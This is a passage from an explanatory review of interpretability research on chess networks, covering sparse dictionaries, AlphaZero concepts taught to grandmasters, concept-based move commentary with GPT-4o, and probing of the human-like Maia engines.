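"Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, so these dictionaries could still learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58, but the dictionary still matched an ordinary one at identifying concepts in one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

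There are several defences of the chess results. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not judging the method itself. They didn't test transcoders or claim that transcoders would show the same gaps. Lin and colleagues use the TopK rule, keeping the 30 largest activations for each square, and TopK did best in the artificial test. Their interventions also have specific effects that a chess player can predict, such as a mating move becoming less attractive when its target square seems defended.

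Even so, a dictionary can explain more than 60 per cent of the variance and still miss most of the true features, as dictionaries with similar scores did in the artificial test. The random network in the study by Karvonen and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that features depend on what the network learned, while the new test is meant to show whether *learning the dictionary* adds anything. A direct test would be to train transcoders with random directions on BT4 and see whether they also produce a convincing story about h7.

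The last objection is that a sparse dictionary gives each feature a straight direction, but language models represent some concepts along curves or surfaces, called manifolds (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. An autoencoder can capture such a shape with a small group of features that are active together, or divide it among many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found an untidy mixture of both.

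Many chess concepts vary by degree, including king safety, mobility and the expected result. Of the checked features in BT4's last layer, one is active when the network's predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. They may be parts of a single scale from losing to winning, with other features covering the values in between. Two features can't establish this, but if they are, an analyst who counted each part as a separate concept would list more concepts than necessary.

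Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry also explains some of the earlier disappointing results. Two autoencoders trained on the same network may divide one curve in different places, so their features disagree even though both describe the curve correctly. Changing a single feature may push the activations off the curve, which would make interventions unreliable. They propose grouping features by how often they are active together or exclude each other. In language models, this method recovered known shapes and found new ones, but they warn that it is unreliable when a feature responds to several unrelated things.

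## Concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

A feature that nobody can name might be an idea that chess players don't have, or an error by the algorithm that found it. Teaching is one way to tell which. If strong players study examples of an unnamed concept and then find moves they would have missed before, the examples probably have something in common that people can learn.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A revised version appeared in PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

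Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. Probes for known chess concepts, like those of McGrath and colleagues, can only find knowledge in the overlap, M ∩ H. Schut and colleagues looked for M − H, what only the machine knows. Their best-known example of such knowledge is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, AlphaGo's team estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000.

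A grandmaster may miss a move because they lack the idea behind it, or because they know the idea but don't think of it in that position. Schut and colleagues count both as superhuman knowledge, which they define to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. If players lack the idea, a list of human concepts meant to explain AlphaZero is missing an entry, but if they know the idea and don't apply it, the list may be complete, and the analyst has to find out how AlphaZero combines the concepts on it.

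### From a line of play to a vector

For any position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects many others. Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has a reason, so some concept is more strongly present along the selected line than along a rejected one. They call such a concept *dynamic* because it belongs to a sequence of positions, whereas a *static* concept belongs to a single position.

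They represent a concept by a vector **v** with one number for each activation in a layer. Its score in a position is **v** · **z**, where **z** contains the layer's activations. For one preferred line and one rejected line, they solve this problem:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ contain the activations at depth t of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively, and T is the depth of the lines. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to 0, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that contains nothing irrelevant. A vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality as written, so the two scores must differ by some minimum amount to produce a useful vector.

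In the following invented example, the layer has three activations, the lines are two positions deep, and the preferred line has to score at least 1 higher at each depth:

| Depth | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 2, 3 | −1, 1, 2 |

The first activation alone is not enough, because it is higher in the preferred line at depth 1 but lower at depth 2. The vector (1, 2, 0) satisfies both conditions, and its entries add up to 3. The vector (0, 0, 0.5) also satisfies them, and the method chooses it because its entries add up to only 0.5. This vector gives the preferred line scores of 2 and 2.5, and the rejected line scores of 1 and 1.5.

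A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the researchers reverse the inequality so the vector represents what the preferred line avoids. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between such lines may be arbitrary.

One pair of lines barely constrains the vector. If the lines are ten positions deep, they provide ten inequalities for 16,384 unknowns, and some vector will almost always satisfy them even if the plan has no single idea behind it. Schut and colleagues therefore add rejected lines that branch off at later points of the preferred line, each with its own inequalities. This makes the vector less likely to mix unrelated things, but the unknowns still far outnumber the inequalities. The method also looks for only one concept per plan, so if a plan depends on two ideas, the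 vector may combine them without any sign that it does.

### Counting directions in human games and AlphaZero's games

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the *rank* of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have rank 2, and adding (1, 1) doesn't raise the rank because it is the sum of the other two.

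| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The researchers searched for new concepts in layer 19, the last residual block, and layer 23, which is in the policy head (Schut, 2025, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*). They chose these layers because the ranks were equal or nearly so in the two value-head layers they compared.

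At layer 19, AlphaZero's games have at least 412 independent directions that the human games lack. Schut and colleagues informally describe rank, the number of independent directions, as a proxy for the number of concepts, and take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge humans don't.

Rank is a poor proxy for that number. A layer can represent more concepts than it has independent directions, as in the earlier dictionary with three features for two activations, and some directions may not represent any concept. A direction along which the activations barely vary also adds as much to the rank as one along which they vary a lot, so the result can depend on how small a variation the analyst treats as rounding error.

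Both sets of games also go through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison is of the positions that arise, not of what the players know. A direction is missing from the human games if none of the sampled positions activates it, but a grandmaster might still understand a position that did if it came up.

Schut argues that greater variety in AlphaZero's positions can't explain the difference, because the human games have the slightly higher rank at the input. But input rank doesn't measure how the pieces are combined. Suppose the input records only whether A and B are true, and a later layer also computes "A and B":

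| Position | Input | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| only A is true | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| only B is true | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| both are true | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first two positions have rank 2 at both the input and the later layer. Adding the third leaves the input's rank at 2 but raises the later layer's rank to 3. AlphaZero's games could therefore have a higher rank in the late layers just because they combine familiar elements more often than human games do. We can't tell from the ranks whether the extra directions are new ideas or new combinations.

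### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They selected positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policy heads preferred different moves.

Their first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, they looked for *prototypes*, other positions where the vector also scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one at every depth. They then chose a student from the earlier saved versions of AlphaZero, taking the latest one that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the test prototypes. This student could play chess but had probably not learned the concept.

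The researchers trained the student on some of the prototypes by minimising

loss = sum of KL(π_teacher, π_student) over the training prototypes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the student's move probabilities differ from AlphaZero's, and is 0 when they are identical. The researchers then measured how often the student chose AlphaZero's move on prototypes it had not trained on.

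The same student improved much less on a concept's prototypes when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when trained on other prototypes of that concept. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

However, a student trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than a student trained on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The prototypes may be better training material in general, perhaps because they contain clearer plans. The student's extra improvement on the concept's own prototypes is better evidence that those prototypes share an idea.

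This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second filter compares how well a concept vector can be reconstructed from the main directions in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (squared error using human directions) − (squared error using AlphaZero's directions)

Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The best reconstruction from the human direction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Multiplying AlphaZero's direction by 5 gives (3, 4), with an error of 0, so the novelty score is 16. The researchers repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the lower error every time.

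The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter sets no minimum margin, so a concept can pass with a score barely above 0. The positions that produced the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which may favour AlphaZero's directions from the start.

Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero *uses* the vector. The student learns from positions and moves, not from the vector, and the novelty score only compares directions. A concept-amplification test in the preprint by Schut and colleagues comes closer to testing use. Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, it intervenes on the activations, here by strengthening a concept's representation. If this changes the play, the network responds to that direction, but AlphaZero may still have chosen the original plan for other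 reasons. The main text of the journal version omits this test and bases its argument on teaching.

### Four grandmasters

In the human study, the grandmasters first solved puzzles made from the prototypes, then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles to use before and after the teaching, and never showed the players labels for the concepts.

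Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. These are the results from the journal version, with percentages added:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

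The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which is 7 of 16. The journal version also lists this player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15. The 15 may be a misprint, but either way the player solved one more puzzle than before.

Together, the players gained 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, an average of 0.85 per concept. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. With these totals, the results would vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.32, and the average gain would be 2.7 standard errors above zero.

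The gains could also be due to luck in how the puzzles were divided between the phases. If the teaching had no effect, each player would have solved the same puzzles in either phase. Under that assumption, if all of a player's puzzles were divided at random, the chance of a gain at least as large as the observed one is about 2 per cent for the first grandmaster, 21 per cent for the second, 33 per cent for the third and 44 per cent for the fourth. The chance of a total gain at least as large as the observed total is also about 2 per cent. The players therefore probably did improve, although much of the evidence comes from the first.

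It is less clear why the grandmasters improved, because the researchers describe no control group of players who studied unrelated positions. Their experiment with the student network included this comparison, and it showed that some of the network's improvement was general rather than specific to the concept being taught. The grandmasters may have benefited in the same way.

The grandmasters may also have learned that the obvious move is often wrong in these puzzles. The researchers chose positions where two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so unusual moves were probably more common than in ordinary games. A player who noticed this could do better in the last phase by looking for a quiet, surprising move, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that it affects top players less because they always look for non-obvious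 ideas.

A larger study could test whether players learned the specific concepts by giving each player some final puzzles from concepts that only another player had studied. If players improved as much on those puzzles as on puzzles from their own concepts, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's play. A larger improvement on their own concepts would be evidence of concept learning.

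A related problem is that players had to find AlphaZero's move to score. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is usually good, but another move may be just as good. A player who learns to predict AlphaZero's preferences will score higher even if their moves are no better than before. Evaluating the players' moves from both phases with a strong engine would show whether their play had improved.

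According to the preprint, the researchers also counted a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasoning. For the third and fourth grandmasters, a different judgement on one or two puzzles could have removed the whole gain.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the puzzles shows how an unusual plan can depend on a small detail. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which puts the bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5 and retreats the bishop to e3 after 9…h6 attacks it. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

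AlphaZero's line continues 10…O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. White gives up the queen, worth 9 points on the beginner's scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. The sacrifice does not lead to immediate checkmate. White continues to develop pieces while Black's king remains vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this line with the pawn on h6, but would be lost without it there.

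Human players know each part of this plan. They provoke pawn moves to weaken a king's position, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen. Combining the two is unusual. The plan is a composite concept whose parts must come in this order, because the sacrifice fails if White plays it before provoking the pawn move.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White has a different plan and plays the quiet move 21.Qd2, which protects a pawn and stops a knight move. In one line, White later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, even though White's king is on b1. The grandmaster described working towards this pawn move as "not natural", since players are usually reluctant to open lines near their own king.

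Schut and colleagues describe the concept shared by two puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this explanation may not fully capture the concept and that what the puzzles have in common may not be clear. The description would also fit many other strong plans, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether a new position is an example. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, but that is too few puzzles to show whether the player had found a more precise pattern.

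The researchers also drew a graph to relate AlphaZero's concepts to human ones. Its nodes are vectors for the new concepts, strategic concepts and Stockfish's functions. The weight of each arrow depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

A positively weighted arrow runs from the concept in these puzzles to White's "space", and a negatively weighted arrow runs back. The researchers suggest that the plan increases White's space and is more likely when White has little to begin with. Positively weighted arrows also run in both directions between the concept and "recapture", perhaps because the plan later wins back material.

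The preprint reports that 29 per cent of the possible arrows are present. If they were distributed at random, about 8 per cent of pairs of concepts would have arrows in both directions. In a graph with 100 human concepts (an invented number), a new concept would therefore have two-way connections with about eight of them by chance. Some of these would probably seem meaningful to a chess player looking for an explanation, so the connections with space and recapture are only a starting point.

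A graph of pairs also can't show that the queen sacrifice is good only if the pawn is on h6. From an arrow from "space" and another from "recapture", a reader can't tell whether both have to be present, whether one is enough, or what happens when they conflict with king safety.

### New concepts or new combinations

The discovered vectors may represent concepts that humans don't have, or familiar concepts that AlphaZero combines and prioritises differently. The grandmasters' low scores before the teaching and their comments that some moves contained "something new" fit both explanations.

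The puzzles that Schut and colleagues explain in detail fit the second explanation better. In another example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Players know how to regroup, but they would rarely choose it over such a promising attack.

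The researchers write that the discovered concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a position, while AlphaZero is more flexible. For example, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board.

They also argue that this doesn't rule out new concepts, because any description in words will resemble the existing ideas those words refer to. A truly new concept may need a new word. That is reasonable, but if a familiar description doesn't count against novelty, the claim of novelty is hard to disprove and needs some other test.

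The novelty filter compares vectors with positions from human games, not with a list of human concepts, so it isn't that test. A network can represent a combination of concepts as a separate direction, as the "A and B" example shows. If human games rarely contain A and B together, the combination will pass the filter even though every player knows both concepts.

A better test would be to predict the vector's scores from a list of human concepts, first with a weighted sum and then with added terms for pairs and triples of concepts. If the added terms made the prediction much more accurate, the new concept would be at least partly a composite of known ones. If every formula failed but players could still learn the concept from examples, that would be stronger evidence that the list is missing something, though not conclusive, because the available formulas for concepts such as king safety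 are poor.

If the concepts are new, no combination of existing human concepts will replace them. An analyst would have to find them in the network and add them to the human concept set, perhaps defining them only by examples until players agreed on names. The grandmaster study suggests that people may be able to learn concepts from examples in this way, at least if they already know chess well.

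If the concepts are combinations, the existing list may need few new entries, but it needs rules for how one concept changes the importance of another. A weighted sum gives a queen the same value wherever Black's h-pawn stands, so it can't explain why the sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. Adding exceptions to the sum brings back the problem of millions of possible composites. The plans AlphaZero chooses show which combinations to examine first.

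Later work on explaining chess moves provides some indirect evidence. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tests explanations that language models write as yes-or-no functions, called motifs. A good motif must be true in positions that follow the best move and false in two other kinds of position: those that follow a weaker move, and near misses, which begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on these three kinds of position.

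When the researchers asked eight language models to explain moves directly, the models' average scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.173. The averages rose to between 0.174 and 0.296 when each explanation came from a collection of motifs that the same model had written and tested on other positions. Many of these motifs combine familiar ideas, such as the bishop pair with equal material. When the researchers used the test answers to pick the best of the motifs that the eight models had selected for each position, the average rose to 0.660. Using the answers to choose inflates this figure, but it suggests that the collections often contained a better explanation that the models failed to select.

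The study explains moves by Stockfish and doesn't examine a network's activations, so it can't show what AlphaZero represents. It does show how much mostly familiar ideas can explain, and how hard it is to know which of them matters in a given position. When two titled players in the study judged the same pair of explanations, they preferred the same one only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. A few grandmasters' comments on whether an idea is new may be similarly unreliable.

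*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of good and bad lines by training a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish them. The result is a dictionary of planning features instead of a separate vector for each plan, but the paper doesn't repeat the test with grandmasters. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* criticises Schut and colleagues for using only standard chess positions. A concept that depends on a castled king and a pawn on h6 might not apply in Chess960.

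Other researchers can't fully repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the grandmasters' individual answers are private. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the human study, so others could give them to new players along with similar positions where the same idea fails. For example, they could change the queen sacrifice puzzle by moving Black's pawn back to h7. A player who understood the plan would then keep the queen, but one who had learned only to expect surprising sacrifices would probably still give it up.

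## Chess commentary and human-like engines: a short list of concepts put to work

A chess commentator usually explains a move with two or three familiar ideas, such as a weak king or a passed pawn. A short list of human concepts suits commentary because readers already know them all. The hard part is choosing the right ones for a particular move. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a chess network's activations to choose the concepts and a language model to write the comment.

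### From a move to a few concepts

The system uses 21 concepts from Stockfish 8, including material and each side's mobility, king safety, threats, space and passed pawns. Kim and colleagues scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish's functions. For each concept, they used the highest-scoring 5 per cent of positions as positive examples and the lowest-scoring 5 per cent as negative examples. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations in a Leela network's last layer before the policy and value heads. The classifier's weights are the concept vector.

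The classifiers were right 91 per cent of the time on average, and 93 per cent of the time for "threats", the function that probes of AlphaZero predicted poorly. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues left out the middle 90 per cent of positions, and telling extreme cases apart is much easier than predicting an exact score. Many moves that need a comment occur in that middle range, where the classifiers could be much less accurate.

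To choose concepts for a move, the system compares each concept's score before and after it:

change = **v** · **z**_after − **v** · **z**_before

Here **v** is the concept vector and **z** contains the activations. Suppose a move raises the score for White's mobility from 1.0 to 1.4, lowers the score for Black's king safety from 0.5 to −1.5, and leaves White's space at 0.8 (invented numbers). Black's king safety changes most, so it gets the highest priority.

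This takes 21 subtractions. The 21 concepts can form 1,330 triples, but the system never evaluates them, because it ranks the concepts one at a time and passes on only the top few. The reader therefore sees far fewer concepts than the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues give.

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, also receives an engine's evaluation of the move, so that its comment can praise or criticise the move accordingly. The prompt lists the attacks on the opponent's pieces and includes an instruction to reason step by step, partly to keep the model from using badly chosen concepts.

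In one example, Black moves the queen to d3, and the system selects the concepts of pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. GPT-4o comments that the move supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3 and keeps up the pressure. It doesn't mention White's king, although a human comment on the same move is about attacking that king. GPT-4o therefore uses only some of the concepts the system selected.

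### How players rated the comments

Five players with an average rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves from an online chess forum. For each move, they saw the original forum comment and four generated ones. One came from GAC, a small language model from 2018 trained on forum comments. The others came from GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation, and the full system with concepts.

The players rated whether each comment was correct, whether it kept to what mattered (relevance), and whether it covered everything important (completeness). Kim and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1:

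| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forum users | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| GAC | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o and engine | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o, engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

Adding the engine's evaluation to GPT-4o raised correctness by 0.07. Adding the concepts raised it by another 0.17, to about the level of the forum comments, and the full system's comments were also the most informative. GAC scored highest for correctness, mainly because its comments contain so little. Its comment on the queen move to d3 was only that Black moves the queen to a safe square.

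The players agreed moderately about correctness, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about relevance and completeness, with a kappa of 0.24, so those ratings depend more on who gave them.

It is less certain that the concepts caused the improvement. With the full system, the error rate for illegal moves and non-existent pieces fell from 0.28 to 0.20, and the rate for misjudged tactics fell from 0.40 to 0.26. The rate for errors about long-term advantages did not fall (0.26 before, 0.28 after), even though concepts such as space and pawns mostly concern these advantages. If only the full system received the list of attacks, that list may explain part of the gain. Testing a version with the list but without the concepts would separate the two effects.

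A smaller experiment tested a single concept, mate in one. GPT-4o solved 56.4 per cent of 1,000 such puzzles without a hint, and 73.6 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a mate in one existed. The same hint raised the weaker GPT-4o-mini's score only from 1.4 to 3.1 per cent. Naming the right concept seems to help most when a model can already work out much of the position. Newer language models may need the hint less.

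Kim and colleagues also had a language model rate the comments, with an engine's evaluation as a guide. The model gave GPT-4o's unaided comments 0.79 for relevance and the forum comments 0.51, while the players had rated the two about equally. The automatic method doesn't rate correctness, so it can't replace players in catching fluent comments that are wrong.

### A true comment that misses the reason

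A comment can be correct without explaining why the move is good. In another example from Kim and colleagues, White's bishop captures a pawn with check, 21.Bxe6+. Black's king is on f7, and Black's queen is behind it on the same diagonal, on g8. White's queen protects the bishop, so the king has to move off the diagonal, and White can then take the queen. Chess players call this a skewer.

The system commented that the move wins a pawn with check, damages Black's pawn structure and exposes the king. When the researchers supplied the game in a different notation, the system added that Black's pieces were poorly coordinated. Neither comment mentions that Black is about to lose the queen. The remarks about the pawn and the check would also be true if Black's queen were on b8, where the bishop couldn't attack it.

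The list of concepts doesn't include skewers. Kim and colleagues also left out forks, pins and open files, which they considered useful, because they had too few labels. The timing of the comparison may also matter, because right after the bishop's move White has won only a pawn and the queen is still on the board. The network's activations may already reflect the coming loss, as AlphaZero's did when a queen was about to be captured, but a vector for "material" doesn't show how the loss will happen.

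Comparing scores before and after a move can also hide the purpose of a defensive move. Suppose White's king safety scores 2 before and after a move, but would drop to −5 after any other move (invented numbers). The change is 0, so the system ignores king safety and may select a small gain in space instead. Comparing the score after the move with the score after an alternative would give a difference of 7. Schut and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they looked for the concepts behind AlphaZero's plans.

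Even a comment that mentioned the skewer might not be a faithful account of the network. The selection step measures how the move changes the concept scores, and it would give the same result whether the policy head assigned the move a probability of 90 per cent or 1 per cent. The moves also came from games between people, so the network hadn't chosen them. To show that the network uses a selected concept, researchers would have to intervene on its activations. A student of chess may need only the true reason for a move, but someone who wants to know how the engine works also needs this test.

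### Networks that learn from human moves

Human concepts might fit better inside a network that imitates people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of AlphaZero-style networks trained on human games from the website Lichess. Each network predicts the moves of players at one rating level, without search. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. Maia predicts a person's exact move up to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for Leela and 38 per cent for Stockfish.

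Players learn rules such as "castle early" and "develop your knights", so a network that predicts their moves should benefit from representing the ideas behind those rules. Maia's play shows such habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves recommended by Maia and Leela, and found that Maia castles more often and favours captures, checks and developing moves more strongly. However, Maia did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did, although people are known to favour advancing over retreating.

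*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, trained linear probes on Maia and Leela and could decode human chess concepts from both. In Maia, most concepts became easier to decode as the level of the imitated players rose. The thesis also found preliminary evidence that decodability peaks in earlier layers for simple concepts than for complex ones. The results for Leela were similar, so human concepts don't clearly fit a network better when it imitates people.

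The rise with playing strength makes sense, because the usual lists of chess concepts come from engine code and expert theory. A player rated 1100 often moves without regard to these concepts. A list suited to such a player might instead include beginners' habits, such as giving check whenever possible.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) combined all skill levels in one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. It predicted human moves more accurately than the best Leela version, by 11.3 percentage points for players rated up to 1600 and by 5.2 points for players above 2000. Strong players choose the engine's move more often, so human-like play and strong play overlap more at that level.

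Tang and colleagues also probed the network for a few concepts. Stockfish's overall evaluation became easier to decode at higher rating settings. The setting made no difference to how easily they could decode whether the player has the bishop pair or can capture the opponent's queen.

### Represented but not acted on

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raises the number of concepts to 172, all of them yes-or-no questions. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Most of the others are forks, pins and similar concepts from McGrath and colleagues. On balanced test sets, the probes for Maia-2 were right about 96 per cent of the time. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across eleven rating settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still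 right about 93 per cent of the time when tested at the lowest.

The thesis found a rise with skill, while Jiao and colleagues found almost none. The design of the networks may explain the difference. The original Maia networks have separate weights, so the one for 1100-rated players may never learn something that only stronger players use. Maia-2 has a single set of weights and processes the board through many convolutional layers before the rating has any effect. The choice of concepts may matter too, since Tang and colleagues also found no change with skill for simple facts about the board.

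If the concepts are equally readable at every setting, something else must cause the weaker play. Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. For 71 concepts, they retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The share still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained that layer only on activations from the highest setting. The activations at low settings must therefore contain most of the information needed to find the best move.

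However, each new layer was trained only on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it. A layer for "the piece on e5 is in danger" could learn to save that piece every time, without judging whether something else was more urgent. On positions selected for other concepts, the new layers did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings. The researchers had already decided which concept mattered when they sorted the positions, and the weak settings may fail at making that decision.

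A second experiment strengthened sparse-autoencoder features associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7 per cent, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent. The probes' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The features clearly influence the move, but a commentary program could not have detected this from the probe scores, which were already high when the network blundered.

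### Concepts that matter together

Ranking concepts one at a time can also miss a combination. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied knight forks of the king and queen in Maia-3, a newer eight-layer network that also takes a rating as input. Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. Averaging the heads' layers, weighted by these changes, gives the typical depth of the computation behind the move.

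Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this depth by 0.86 layers for forks. Litman then edited the positions so that the same knight move only gave check or only attacked the queen. The shifts were 0.40 and 0.34 layers, which total less than the fork's shift. The contrast is probably greater than that, because the best alternative to a knight fork also shifted by about 0.34 layers. Subtracting that general shift leaves about half a layer for the fork and almost nothing for either part. Depth doesn't measure how much a concept influences the move, but the result fits a network that treats the fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen.

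A commentary system that ranked "check" and "attack on the queen" separately could select both and still not convey that together they win the queen. GPT-4o would have to infer that from the position, and it often got such tactics wrong. Adding "fork" to the list would fix this case, and comments could stay just as short if the system selected three concepts per move, whether the list had 21 concepts or 200. But someone has to think of each combination first and label enough examples of it.
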